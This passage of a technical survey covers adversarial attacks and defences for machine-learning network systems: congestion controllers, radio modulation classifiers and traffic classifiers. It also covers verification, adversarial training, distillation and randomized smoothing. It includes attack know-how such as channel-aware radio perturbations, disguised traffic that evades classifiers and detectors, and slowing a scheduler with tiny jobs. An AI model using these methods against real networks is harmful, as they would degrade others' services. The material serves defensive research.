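ReGuard's own repair method adds rules to the controller without changing its neural network. It compares the controller's decisions with the reference's, looks for recurring mistakes, and turns them into rules based on what the controller can observe. For Sage, a rule can raise or lower the proposed action by a small fixed step, and the action stays unchanged if no rule applies. Sage makes a decision every 10 milliseconds. Its own computation takes 41% of that time, and the rules raise the total to about 50%.

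Hè and colleagues say that this protection removes 79% to 85% of the gaps. Their table supports that for Sage and Pensieve, but Park's gap fell from 0.335 to 0.091, a reduction of 73%. They then ran three rounds of searching for conditions that hurt the protected controllers and adding rules. After that, the average gap that a new search could find was about 75% smaller for Pensieve and more than 90% smaller for the other two. This is a fairer test than replaying the old conditions, but it still relies on the same search method.

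### Hand-written protocols fail too

Large gaps don't by themselves show that learned controllers are unusually fragile, because hand-written ones also have them. Ahmed and colleagues built AdvNet to test real protocol code, mostly from the Linux kernel, in emulated networks. Its score is

score = (reference − target) / max(reference, target)

If the reference protocol reaches 80 Mbps and the target 20 Mbps under the same conditions, the score is 0.75.

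AdvNet varies bandwidth between 1 and 100 Mbps and delay between 5 and 100 milliseconds, changing them every 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. Ahmed and colleagues dropped reinforcement learning because the adversary would have had to act in step with two running protocols, and small timing differences disrupted it. Instead, they use a genetic algorithm that combines and mutates whole sequences of network conditions and keeps those with high scores.

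AdvNet compared each of 17 Linux protocols with the other 16 under two performance goals, for a total of 544 tests. It found damaging conditions in 448 of them (82%). At two hours per test, the full set took about 1,090 hours. When the reference was the link's full capacity instead of another protocol, the most damaging conditions scored 79% against BBR and 41% against Reno, a much older protocol.

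One of the BBR failures came from an error in the Linux kernel. AdvNet kept the delay high for about a second and then cut it sharply, so later packets overtook earlier ones. The receiver reported the late packets as missing, the sender resent one, and the kernel mishandled the duplicate, repeatedly requesting data it already had until BBR stopped and waited for a timeout. A search over the inputs of a neural network wouldn't have found this error, because it wasn't in the control algorithm.

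*CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested two learned controllers, Orca and Canopy, and two traditional ones, Vegas and BBR, against an adversary that reacts to the controller as it runs. According to a summary of the paper, the learned controllers were generally more robust, and training on adversarial conditions improved them further. Four controllers are too few to rank the two approaches, and Sage's losses to BBR show that the result depends on which controllers are compared.

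### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification can prove that no conditions make a system violate a requirement, which a failed search can't, but the requirement must be stated precisely. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) introduced a verification tool called whiRL and applied it to learned congestion control, video streaming and job scheduling. The tool proved that the systems met some natural requirements and found specific scenarios in which they violated other basic ones.

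Requirements for Aurora, an early learned congestion controller, include eventually raising its sending rate if conditions stay excellent and lowering it in the next step if conditions are poor. The verifier receives the neural network's weights, the range of inputs that counts as excellent or poor, and a description of which state can follow which. It then searches for a violation of a requirement. If it proves that none exists, that requirement holds for every input in the range.

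Requirements that include the word "eventually" are harder because the verifier has to follow several decisions. It can join k copies of the neural network, one per step, and look for a violation within k steps. This finds errors but can't exclude one at step k + 1. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of RL-Driven Systems*, extended whiRL with methods that include k-induction, which needs two proofs:

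1. The requirement holds during the first k steps.
2. Whenever it has held for k steps in a row, it also holds in the next.

Together, these cover runs of any length. If the second proof fails, the tool increases k and tries again.

Verification does not change the controller, so it does not reduce its performance, but the computation can grow very quickly. Many neural networks consist of units that are either active or inactive. With 50 such units and three steps, there are up to 2¹⁵⁰ combinations to consider, although a good solver can exclude most of them without checking them individually.

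Modelling the network is a bigger obstacle for Sage. Hè and colleagues argue that a verifier would need a logical model of how each sending decision affects the packets in flight, the queue, losses and delays, and finally Sage's next observation. They consider an accurate model prohibitively difficult to build and warn that a simplified one could miss the real worst case. The requirements are also too weak to rule out large regret, because a controller that always raises its rate eventually may still do so far too slowly.

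### Training a controller with certificates

Verification normally happens after training, so a controller that fails a requirement has to be trained again. C3 and Canopy instead make verification part of training. In *Canopy* (2024), a certificate bounds the controller's worst-case behaviour, and the training reward takes that bound into account. The framework covers five properties and considers a single flow.

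One common way to obtain such a bound is to pass a whole range of inputs through the model. Take a toy controller that changes its rate by

u = 2 · max(0, c − d) − 0.1

where d is the delay, scaled from 0 to 1, and c is a number set by training. The property is that the controller must not raise its rate when d is between 0.5 and 1.

With c = 0.6, c − d lies between −0.4 and 0.1. The larger of c − d and zero therefore lies between 0 and 0.1, and u lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Half of this range violates the property, so the training could give the controller half the full score. If training lowers c to 0.55, the range of u becomes −0.1 to 0, and the property holds for every delay from 0.5 to 1. The share of the range that satisfies the property shows that c = 0.6 is closer to meeting it than c = 0.9, whereas a yes-or-no check would reject both.

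The change that made the proof possible also makes this toy controller speed up more slowly. At a low delay of 0.2, it now raises its rate by 0.6 instead of 0.7. A certified controller can therefore be slower to use an empty link, and how much slower depends on the property and the training.

Calculating with ranges takes roughly twice as much work as an ordinary pass through the model, because each value needs a lower and an upper limit. This is much less work than a full search for violations, but the limits can be too wide. For x between 0 and 1, this method gives x − x a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. A controller may therefore satisfy a property that this method cannot prove. The limits must also be recalculated whenever the weights change during training, but the finished controller runs at its normal speed.

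Certificates for a single flow don't cover an important kind of failure, in which one flow starves another. In some of AdvNet's tests, Cubic got 12 times the throughput of BBR version 1 when the two shared a link. Under the same conditions, BBR version 3 got almost 12 times the throughput of Cubic.

### Who could impose these conditions?

To set the bandwidth and delay of someone else's connection, an attacker must control a router or link on its path. The same attacker could drop the packets instead, so carefully timed changes make sense only if the attacker wants to hide the interference. For example, an internet provider could disrupt playback on a rival's video service while the average speed still looked normal.

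The attacker would also need a copy of the controller, because all these searches run the target many times. ReGuard's adversary observes the controller's state while choosing conditions, which an outsider normally can't do. AdvNet's sequences are easier to reuse because the search fixes them before the test. But Ahmed and colleagues found that the highest-scoring sequences did noticeably less damage when tested again, because small timing differences had inflated their scores. On the public internet, other people's traffic would make the results vary more.

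Ahmed and colleagues present AdvNet as a stress test that complements tests under realistic conditions. They argue that failures are worth finding even under conditions that don't currently occur, because the same protocol code has to work on very different networks. Chen and colleagues likewise don't claim that their tests with corrupted input signals model realistic attackers. "Stress test" seems the right description for the searches over bandwidth and delay. The kernel error shows that such a test can be useful without an attacker, since delay could also drop suddenly when a phone switches networks.

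Other attackers need less control. Anyone whose traffic crosses the same bottleneck can reduce the available bandwidth by sending bursts of packets. CC-Fuzz, an earlier testing tool that Ahmed and colleagues discuss, generates such competing traffic. This kind of attacker can only take bandwidth away and has to guess how full the queue is. *aBBRate* (Peterson, Jero and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks on BBR that manipulate acknowledgements, the messages a receiver sends to confirm which data has arrived. BBR estimates the path's bandwidth and delay from this feedback, so false acknowledgements can distort these estimates without any change to the link. *(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (Meier, Holterbach and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates attacks on several data-driven network systems and compares the problem to the "blue boxes" of the 1960s, devices that exploited the telephone network's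 own signals.

Of the three controllers that ReGuard tested, Park is probably the easiest for an outsider to attack. The search could vary only the timing and size of jobs, which anyone allowed to submit jobs can control for their own. Park handles small jobs poorly. In the conditions ReGuard found, it sent 76.3% of all jobs to one of the slowest servers, compared with 5.6% normally, and at least one fast server was idle 98% of the time. An attacker might therefore slow the service by sending many tiny requests, even though its fast servers could easily handle them. Hè and colleagues showed this only in simulation, where the search controlled every job. A real attacker's requests would be mixed with other users' requests, and a limit on requests per client would force the attacker to use many accounts or a botnet.

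## Defending radio and traffic classifiers within a computing budget

The rules that ReGuard adds to Sage slow every decision the controller makes. Adversarial training, the standard way to harden a classifier, makes training several times slower but doesn't change the finished model's size or speed.

Suppose a radio receiver classifies 1,000 signals per second, using a model trained on 100 passes through 110,000 examples. If a backward pass takes twice as much computing as a forward pass, ordinary training takes as much computing as 33 million classifications. A defence that requires eight times as much computing for training adds the equivalent of another 231 million classifications, which the receiver performs in under three days. After that, a defence that runs a second model of the same size beside the classifier will have added more computing than the longer training did. The receiver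 also has to run the second model on its own battery, whereas training can take place on a server.

### What adversarial training costs

Madry and colleagues, who popularised PGD training, describe adversarial training as a problem with two levels:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximisation searches for the most damaging change to each training example. The outer minimisation adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to lower the loss on the changed examples. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network of useful size, so training approximates it with K steps of PGD.

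Each PGD step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient. Updating the parameters takes one more forward and backward pass, so training with K PGD steps takes about K + 1 times as long as usual. That is 8 times as long for K = 7 and twice as long for a one-step attack. Versions that also train on the unaltered examples take about K + 2 times as long.

Hardening a model that already works can take less computation than adversarial training from scratch. If fine-tuning takes a tenth as many rounds as the original training, seven-step adversarial training adds 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 of the original computation. Another method, from Shafahi and colleagues, uses each backward pass to update both the parameters and the perturbation. It repeats every batch several times and goes through the data proportionally fewer times, so the total computation stays close to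 that of ordinary training.

### Why one-step training can collapse

One-step training takes only twice as much computation as ordinary training, but it can fail abruptly. When it does, accuracy against FGSM stays high or rises while accuracy against PGD drops to almost zero, sometimes within a single pass through the data. Wong, Rice and Kolter called this catastrophic overfitting in 2020.

The toy detector from the first section resisted FGSM, which overshot, but PGD got the flow past it within the same perturbation budget. Training against FGSM alone encourages this kind of curvature in a model, because it keeps the loss low at the one point FGSM tests. The worst points in the permitted region remain, but training never includes them.

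The simplest precaution is to run PGD on a small batch occasionally and go back to an earlier version of the model if accuracy collapses. Wong and colleagues also start the single step from a random point within the perturbation budget, so that the model doesn't overfit to one fixed end point. This helps, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it doesn't reliably prevent the collapse at larger perturbation budgets. They add a penalty when the gradients at nearby points differ in direction. For the toy detector, the cosine between the gradients at the start and at FGSM's end point is about −0.28, so such a penalty would push the model towards a straighter boundary. The penalty requires extra computation, because training has to compute how the gradients themselves change, and this offsets part of the reduction gained from using a single step. Another compromise is to train with two or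 three PGD steps, which takes three or four times as much computation as ordinary training.

### Signal power and the path to the receiver

Recognising a signal's modulation is a good test of these trade-offs because the classifier may run on a small battery-powered device. The main resource an attacker needs here is signal power. Researchers express it as the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs* (2023) defines as the perturbation's power at the receiver divided by the noise power there.

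If the signal is ten times as strong as the noise (a signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, of 10 dB), a PNR of −10 dB means that the perturbation has 10% of the noise's power and 1% of the signal's. Random interference of that strength would only lower the SNR from 10 to about 9.6 dB. To convert a PNR into the budget ε that an attack algorithm needs, researchers use

ε = √(PNR · ‖x‖₂² / (SNR + 1))

with both ratios as plain numbers. The "+ 1" is there because the recorded signal x already contains noise. At an SNR of 10 and a PNR of 0.1, ε is about 9.5% of the length of x.

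A PNR measured at the receiver doesn't include the power lost between the attacker and the receiver. If only a thousandth of the transmitted power arrives, the attacker has to transmit a thousand times the perturbation power used to calculate the PNR. The channel also shifts the phase of each part of the perturbation, and with the wrong phase it can have no effect or even help the classifier.

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, simulated this effect. The receiver gets

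r = H_t · x + H_a · δ + n

where H_t is the channel from the transmitter, H_a the channel from the attacker, and n the noise. Earlier attacks had mostly assumed that δ arrives unchanged. With a realistic channel and a low PNR, such an attack did hardly more damage than no attack.

In a two-sample example, the classifier's loss rises by the sum of the two received perturbation values. The attacker's channel flips the sign of the first value without weakening it, and reduces the second to a tenth of its transmitted value. Each attack transmits with a total power of 1.

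| Attack | Transmitted | Received | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the channel | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.07) | −0.64 |
| Inverts the channel | (−0.10, 0.995) | (0.10, 0.10) | +0.20 |
| Follows the strong path | (−0.995, 0.10) | (0.995, 0.01) | +1.00 |

The attack that does not account for the channel strengthens the correct answer. Inverting the channel delivers the intended shape but puts nearly all the power into the weak path. The last attack multiplies each slope by the channel's gain, which corrects the sign and concentrates power where most of it gets through. Kim and colleagues call this the maximum received perturbation power attack, and it also did much better than inversion in their simulations.

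The attacker also needs to know about the radio channel to the receiver, which image attackers never need. In the simulations, a universal perturbation computed from 40 previously recorded signals with the exact channel did more damage than an attack that knew the exact signal but only the channel's statistics. A perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on a second one, so to fool both with one transmission, the attacker had to include both channels in the calculation. If a receiver also transmits on the same frequency, an attacker can estimate the channel from its signals, but this doesn't work with a receiver that only listens. The attacker also has to synchronise the perturbation with someone else's signal, which Kim and colleagues assume is possible.

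As a defence, they trained the classifier on extra copies of each signal with random noise added. They preferred this to adversarial training because the receiver doesn't need to know which attack to expect. Weak noise improved accuracy at every PNR they tested, apparently because the data set is small for the size of the network, so the extra copies also helped the network learn. Stronger noise made the classifier less accurate under small perturbations but more robust to large ones.

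Noise takes almost no time to generate, but the network still has to process every noisy copy. With 20 noisy copies for each original, every round of training has 21 times as many examples and takes as much computation as adversarial training with 20 PGD steps. The finished classifier runs at its normal speed, unless the operator also uses randomized smoothing and classifies many noisy copies of each incoming signal.

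### Passing robustness to a smaller model

Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021), in *SafeAMC*, had already found that adversarial training helped modulation classifiers with some families of modulation. Many modulations encode bits as points in a plane. In attacks on an adversarially trained classifier, the perturbations shifted the received points towards those of the most similar other modulation. The classifier therefore relies on features that distinguish the signals. This also suggests that two modulations with closely spaced points will remain easy to confuse, even after adversarial training.

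Small models benefit less from adversarial training. In *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a large and a compact transformer on a public dataset of simulated signals with eleven modulations. The table shows both models' accuracy under white-box PGD at an SNR of 10 dB.

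| PNR | Perturbation's share of signal power | Large transformer | Compact transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 dB | 0.01% | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| −20 dB | 0.1% | 82.2% | 74.5% |
| −10 dB | 1% | 63.1% | 50.8% |

The perturbation at −30 dB is so faint that the accuracies in the first row are probably close to those without an attack. The compact model is about 7 percentage points behind in that row and about 12 behind in the last.

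To close this gap, Zhang and colleagues adversarially train the large transformer, which has four layers and 801,675 parameters, and distil it into a student with two layers and 230,699 parameters. The teacher in the defensive distillation tested on O-RAN apps was not adversarially trained.

A transformer cuts the signal into short pieces called patches. For each patch, it computes how much weight to give every other patch. These weights form the attention map

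A = softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d)

where Q and K are two sets of numbers that the layer computes from the patches, d is the length of each entry in K, and softmax turns every row into positive weights that add up to 1. The student's training works as follows:

1. Run three-step PGD against the student to create an adversarial version of each signal.
2. Feed that version to both models and record their attention maps.
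3. Adjust the student so that it gives the correct label and its maps resemble the teacher's.

The loss for the student is

CE(S(x′), y) + Σₖ₌₁³ ‖A_T,ₖ − A_S,₁‖₂ + Σₖ₌₂⁴ ‖A_T,ₖ − A_S,₂‖₂

CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how wrong the predicted class probabilities are. S(x′) is the student's output for the adversarial signal x′, and A_T,ₖ and A_S,ₖ are the teacher's and student's maps from layer k. The student's first layer learns from the teacher's first three layers, and its second layer learns from the teacher's last three layers.

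Earlier robust distillation methods copy the teacher's output probabilities instead. ARD trains the student to match, on an adversarial input, the teacher's output on the clean one. RSLAD also uses the teacher's probabilities to craft the attack and drops the true labels. AKD combines a robust teacher with an ordinary one. The table compares these methods under PGD at a PNR of −10 dB. The third column shows the average length of the loss gradient, which indicates how much a small change in the signal changes the loss.

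| Training method | Accuracy under PGD | Average gradient length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | about 37% | 0.066 |
| Adversarial training | about 51% | 0.039 |
| ARD | about 53% | 0.031 |
| AKD | about 53% | 0.040 |
| RSLAD | about 53% | 0.032 |
| Attention maps (Zhang and colleagues) | about 63% | 0.015 |

(Most of the accuracies follow from the differences that Zhang and colleagues report.)

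The student matches its teacher's 63.1% accuracy with 29% of the parameters. Zhang and colleagues tested 1,000 signals and averaged ten runs, so a lead of 10 percentage points is unlikely to be chance. On a second dataset with bursts of noise and fading (variation in signal strength caused by reflections), the method was 19.0 points more accurate than adversarial training under one type of fading and 9.6 points under another, although the perturbation had only about 0.1% of the signal's power.

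A small gradient doesn't prove robustness, because gradient masking also produces one. If masking alone explained the student's small gradients, examples crafted on a surrogate model should fool it more often than a direct attack. But at −10 dB, the student was 80.0% accurate on PGD examples from a smaller surrogate, compared with about 63% under direct attack. These tests still relied on model gradients, so an attack that needs no gradients would be a stronger check.

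The loss contains no term for unaltered signals, so accuracy on them could have fallen. It probably stayed above 80%, since the student was 82.9% accurate against transferred examples at −20 dB.

### What the smaller model saves

At four bytes per parameter, the student's weights take up about 0.9 megabytes, compared with 3.2 for the teacher's. Storing each parameter in one byte would reduce the student's weights to about 0.23 megabytes, but the rounding changes the model, so its robustness would need retesting.

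The extra computing is needed during training. If work is proportional to the number of parameters and every model trains for the same number of rounds, adversarial training of the compact model takes 5 times as much computing as its ordinary training, because Zhang and colleagues use three PGD steps and also include the unaltered signals. Relative to the same ordinary training, distillation takes about 5.2 times as much computing for the student and another 17.4 times for the teacher. The total is more than four times what adversarial training of the compact model takes. However, an operator with several kinds of device can reuse the teacher, and no device has to run it.

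Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on a desktop graphics card, so the case for running the student model on low-power devices rests on its parameter count. That count determines how much storage the weights need, but it predicts speed and energy use less reliably. In a transformer, computation also grows with the square of the number of patches, and on small chips, moving data in and out of memory can use more energy than the arithmetic. A manufacturer would need to time the model on the device's own chip and measure the energy per classification.

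*Data-Driven Subsampling in the Presence of an Adversarial Actor* (2024) explores a defence that could also reduce the computation needed for each decision. The classifier uses only a subset of the recorded samples, selected through training. Halving the samples would halve the number of patches in a transformer and cut its attention computation to about a quarter. An attacker who doesn't know which samples are selected wastes power on discarded ones, but an attacker who knows can concentrate all their power on the samples the classifier uses.

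Zhang and colleagues study an unusual case in which the defender is an eavesdropper trying to recognise the modulation of an opponent's transmission. The opponent is the attacker, and hides the modulation by adding a perturbation to its own signal. Because the perturbation travels through the same channel as the signal and needs no separate synchronisation, the opponent avoids two of the obstacles that Kim and colleagues describe, but it still has to know or guess the eavesdropper's model.

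### Adversarial traffic that obeys the rules

Adversarial training is harder for traffic classifiers because PGD can produce feature values that no real flow has, such as a minimum gap between packets that is larger than the maximum. In *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, Jin and Apostolaki (2024) argue that training on such impossible examples lowers accuracy on ordinary traffic and adds little robustness. PANTS, which also appeared as an attack in the NetGuise tests, instead generates packet sequences that an attacker could send.

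PANTS first uses PGD to find feature values that would fool the classifier. For models without gradients, such as random forests, it instead estimates slopes from the model's outputs. It then passes these values to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that either finds numbers that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or reports that none exist. The conditions describe how the classifier computes its features, what the attacker can do, and which network rules apply.

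An example flow has three packets, with gaps of 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds and sizes of 200, 900 and 400 bytes. The attacker sends the first and third packets, and can delay them by a total of up to 20% of the flow's duration, or 12 milliseconds, and pad each to at most 1,500 bytes. PGD computes a target average gap of 24 milliseconds, a target longest gap of 35 milliseconds and a target average size of 700 bytes.

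- The average gap requires a total delay of 12 milliseconds, exactly the limit.
- The longest gap requires 5 of those before the third packet, which leaves 7 for the first.
- The average size requires 600 bytes of padding, for example 300 on each packet.

The solver can return gaps of 17, 20 and 35 milliseconds and sizes of 500, 900 and 700 bytes. If PGD's output had also included a shortest gap of 25 milliseconds, no solution would exist, because the attacker can't delay the second packet.

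Many of PGD's feature changes cannot be made together, so PANTS adds them one at a time, starting with the largest. If the solver finds no solution, PANTS drops the latest change and tries the next. It never drops the attacker's limits or the network rules. PANTS then runs the classifier on each sequence it finds to check whether the label is wrong.

Long flows can be too much for the solver to handle, and inserting packets takes especially heavy computation because every combination of positions needs a separate run. A 30-packet flow with up to 20 insertions would require about 78 trillion runs. PANTS therefore splits a flow into chunks and inserts packets only at the end of each chunk.

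### What PANTS found and what retraining achieved

Jin and Apostolaki trained four kinds of model for each of three tasks: detecting VPN traffic, identifying mobile apps, and estimating the resolution of video calls. Of the two attackers they considered, one controls an end of the connection and can delay, pad and insert packets. The other sits on the path and can only delay packets in one direction, by up to 20% of the flow's duration.

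Across all tests, PANTS had a median attack success rate of 35.3%, compared with 19.6% for Amoeba and 10.3% for BAP, a white-box method that learns to alter each packet separately. Success rates varied widely between tests, and the stronger attacker fooled the app-identifying transformer 99.8% of the time. PANTS uses knowledge of the model and Amoeba doesn't, so the comparison is a better guide to their usefulness for testing than to which is the better attack. PANTS's results also varied less between runs, which makes it easier for an operator to tell whether a change to the classifier has helped.

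Jin and Apostolaki retrain without the min-max procedure. They train a classifier normally, use PANTS to generate adversarial flows against it, add these to the original data, and fine-tune the classifier. They repeat this several times. The original flows stay in the training data, so the classifier continues to train on ordinary traffic. They also keep generated flows that failed to fool the classifier, since these lie close to its decision boundary and help refine it.

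Jin and Apostolaki report that retraining improved robustness by 52.7% without sacrificing accuracy. If the percentage refers to the attack success rate, a rate of 35.3% would fall to about 17%. The improvement extended to attackers with abilities the training hadn't included. PANTS's flows were also 142% more effective for retraining than Amoeba's, possibly because Amoeba repeatedly exploits one weakness instead of finding others. Adding more data alone wasn't enough, since realistic synthetic flows from a generator called NetShare were at least 92% less effective for three kinds of model and didn't help the fourth at all.

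Standard adversarial training with PGD also made the classifiers less vulnerable, but it clearly reduced their accuracy. PANTS preserves accuracy better, though this advantage is slightly overstated. The four VPN detectors' accuracies ranged from 89.0% to 94.0% before retraining and from 86.0% to 93.8% afterwards. For app identification, the lowest accuracy fell from 76.7% to 74.0%.

Generating the flows takes far longer than a few PGD steps. PANTS produces about 1.7 examples per second, and Jin and Apostolaki used between 1.16 and 180 examples per original flow, depending on the task, model and attacker. At that speed, one round on the app data set, which has about 5,700 training flows, would take between a little over an hour and about a week. More processors would shorten this, because separate flows can run in parallel. Jin and Apostolaki consider the speed sufficient because operators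 rarely retrain traffic classifiers. It may not be sufficient against an attacker who adapts, since NetMasquerade needs only about an hour to train against a new detector.

A retrained neural network runs as fast as before, but a random forest trained on many more flows may grow more or deeper branches. This could be a problem for detectors that have to fit inside a network switch.

The guarantee that a flow still works depends on how complete the rules are. A limit of 20% on total delay allows a 12-second pause in a one-minute call, which would make the call useless. An operator can also limit the length of each pause, but only if they anticipate the problem. All three tasks involve ordinary traffic, so the experiments don't show whether a disguised attack flow would still do its damage.

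### Detectors in front of the model

A detector for adversarial inputs, placed in front of the classifier, avoids retraining but adds work to every decision.

| Type of detector | Extra work per input | How an informed attacker responds |
|---|---|---|
| Checks simple statistics, such as the spread of delays | very little | keeps the statistics in the normal range |
| Classifies a smoothed or rounded copy as well and compares the labels | one more run of the classifier | looks for a change that survives the smoothing |
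| Tries to reconstruct the input and rejects large errors | one run of a second network | keeps the reconstruction error low |
| Uses a classifier trained on known adversarial examples | one run of a second network | attacks both classifiers at once |

All four responses fit one formula. If D is the detector's suspicion score and τ the level at which it rejects an input, the attacker solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · max(0, D(x + δ) − τ) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

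The second term penalises changes that the detector would detect, and λ sets its weight. If the detector has no useful gradients, the attacker can approximate it with a surrogate. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner used attacks of this kind to evade ten published detectors. Those detectors examined images, but the method does not require image inputs.

A detector can still make an attack harder, because the attacker must fool the classifier and evade the detector within the same budget. Doing both may take more signal power or more padding. An attacker who doesn't know about the detector, or can't copy it, may fail altogether.

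False alarms are a bigger practical obstacle on networks than in laboratory tests. If 100 of a million flows are adversarial, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. An operator who blocked every flagged flow would mostly block customers' legitimate traffic.

Sending flagged inputs to a larger, more robust model would do less harm than blocking them. If the detector needs 10% as much computing as a compact classifier and the larger model needs 3.5 times as much, flagging 5% of inputs raises the average computing per decision by 0.1 + 0.05 × 3.5, or about 28%. Running the larger model on every input would raise it by 250%. But an attacker could deliberately send inputs that trigger the detector, increasing the computing load and draining a small device's battery.

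Adversarial traffic is also hard to distinguish from normal traffic. The on-path attacker in the PANTS experiments only delays packets, as ordinary congestion does, and NetMasquerade fills in values that are typical of normal flows. A detector strict enough to catch either would probably flag many legitimate users on slow connections.

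## Certified robustness for traffic classifiers

Retraining with PANTS protects a traffic classifier against the kinds of flows it can find, but a better search might find others. A certificate rules this out within stated limits by proving that no change smaller than a certain size alters the classifier's decision, whatever method the attacker uses. These limits matter for traffic because most proofs cover changes to features, while attackers change packets.

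### What a certificate asserts

For a classifier g and an input x, a certificate gives a radius R such that

g(x + δ) = g(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R

Each input has its own radius, and an input close to the decision boundary may have none. The certificate also doesn't guarantee that g(x) is the right label. If the classifier mistakes a malicious flow for ordinary traffic, that flow can still have a large radius, and slight changes then won't correct the mistake. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

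A detector in operation receives only the altered flow, x + δ, so it can compute the radius of that flow but not of the original, on which the protection depends. Certified accuracy on test data therefore estimates what share of original flows are protected.

Adversarial training with PGD, the 2023 survey's example of a provable defence, provides no certificate. The highest loss that PGD finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a proof needs an upper bound. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that after such training one can say only that a specific attack found no change that fools the classifier.

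Some verification methods provide an upper bound by analysing the network's calculations. Exact methods determine whether any successful change exists within the radius, but according to Cohen and colleagues, none had worked by 2019 on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods, such as the range calculations used for congestion controllers, sometimes fail to prove that safe inputs are safe.

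### How random noise leads to a proof

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g without analysing f. To label an input, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every feature to many copies of the input, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common label.

Suppose f gives label A to a share p of all possible noisy copies of x, with p above one half. If an attacker moves x by δ, the noisy copies also move by δ, and A's share can fall. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all classifiers that give A the share p at x, this share falls furthest when the decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ.

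This reduces the problem to one dimension. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The flat boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x, and after the move, A's share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

A keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means

‖δ‖₂ < R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.966, the boundary is about 0.46 away. A change of length 0.3 leaves A with at least 73% of the votes, but one of length 0.5 could reduce its share to 43%, so the proof no longer guarantees that A wins.

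The full theorem also uses an upper bound q on the share of the runner-up label:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

The runner-up's vote share can't exceed 1 − p, and setting q = 1 − p gives the simpler formula. The theorem holds however f works. The bound is tight, because for any change longer than R, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its label.

The defender cannot compute p exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it. They use a small batch of noisy copies to pick the leading label, then measure that label's share of the votes in a larger, separate batch. A standard statistical formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, then gives a lower limit for p that is wrong with probability at most α. If this limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains. With 200 copies in the larger batch and α = 0.001, at least 123 must be classified as the leading label for the procedure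 not to abstain.

Cohen and colleagues used the method on ImageNet, where provable methods perform worse, according to the 2023 survey. The second column shows the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images.

| σ | Ordinary accuracy | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

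These radii are small compared with the changes allowed in attack experiments. A 224 × 224 colour image has about 150,000 values, and changing each by a third of one brightness level (out of 255) produces a total change of length 0.5. The defences in AutoAdvExBench faced changes of up to eight levels per value.

### What more copies achieve

The number of noisy copies limits the radius even when they all agree, because a finite sample can't prove that p is 1. If all N copies agree, the lower limit for p is α^(1/N). The table uses σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

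| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower limit for p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | below 0.001 |
| 200 | 0.966 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

Going from 200 to 100,000 copies takes 500 times the computation but only roughly doubles the certified radius. Extra copies help even less when the votes are split. If 90% of copies agree, 200 copies certify a radius of about 0.23, and no number of copies can certify a radius above 0.32.

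An operator can avoid most of this work by choosing the required radius beforehand. A change of 0.05 in each of 14 features has a length of 0.187, and 27 agreeing copies are enough to certify that radius. If some copies disagree, the operator can draw more, but must fix the number of checks in advance and divide α among them, because each check adds a chance of error. With ten checks, the first 36 copies would have to agree instead of 27. Clear cases would still finish early, leaving more computation for doubtful ones.

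Stronger noise can also increase the radius. Doubling σ doubles the radius without extra computation, provided the same share of noisy copies still agrees on the class. That share depends on how well the classifier handles noisy inputs, so defenders usually train it on noisy examples.

Even an operator who doesn't need a certified radius for every flow has to run the classifier several times per decision, because the guarantee applies to the vote across runs, not to any single run.

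### Fitting the noise to traffic features

Adding the same amount of noise to every feature suits pixels, which all measure the same thing. Traffic features include durations, packet counts and sizes, and a classifier may be very sensitive to one and barely sensitive to another. If the noise is weak enough for the sensitive feature, the certified radius for the others is smaller than it needs to be.

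Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, fit the noise to each feature instead. (They are a different group from the one behind the 2023 survey.) In the simpler version, BARS-L, the noise in feature i has its own standard deviation wᵢ, and the label stays the same for every change that satisfies

√(Σᵢ (δᵢ/wᵢ)²) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p)

The certified region is now an ellipse. With w = (0.05, 0.5) and Φ⁻¹(p) = 2, the attacker can change the first feature alone by up to 0.1 or the second alone by up to 1 without affecting the label. Changing them together by 0.08 and 0.6 reaches the edge of the region.

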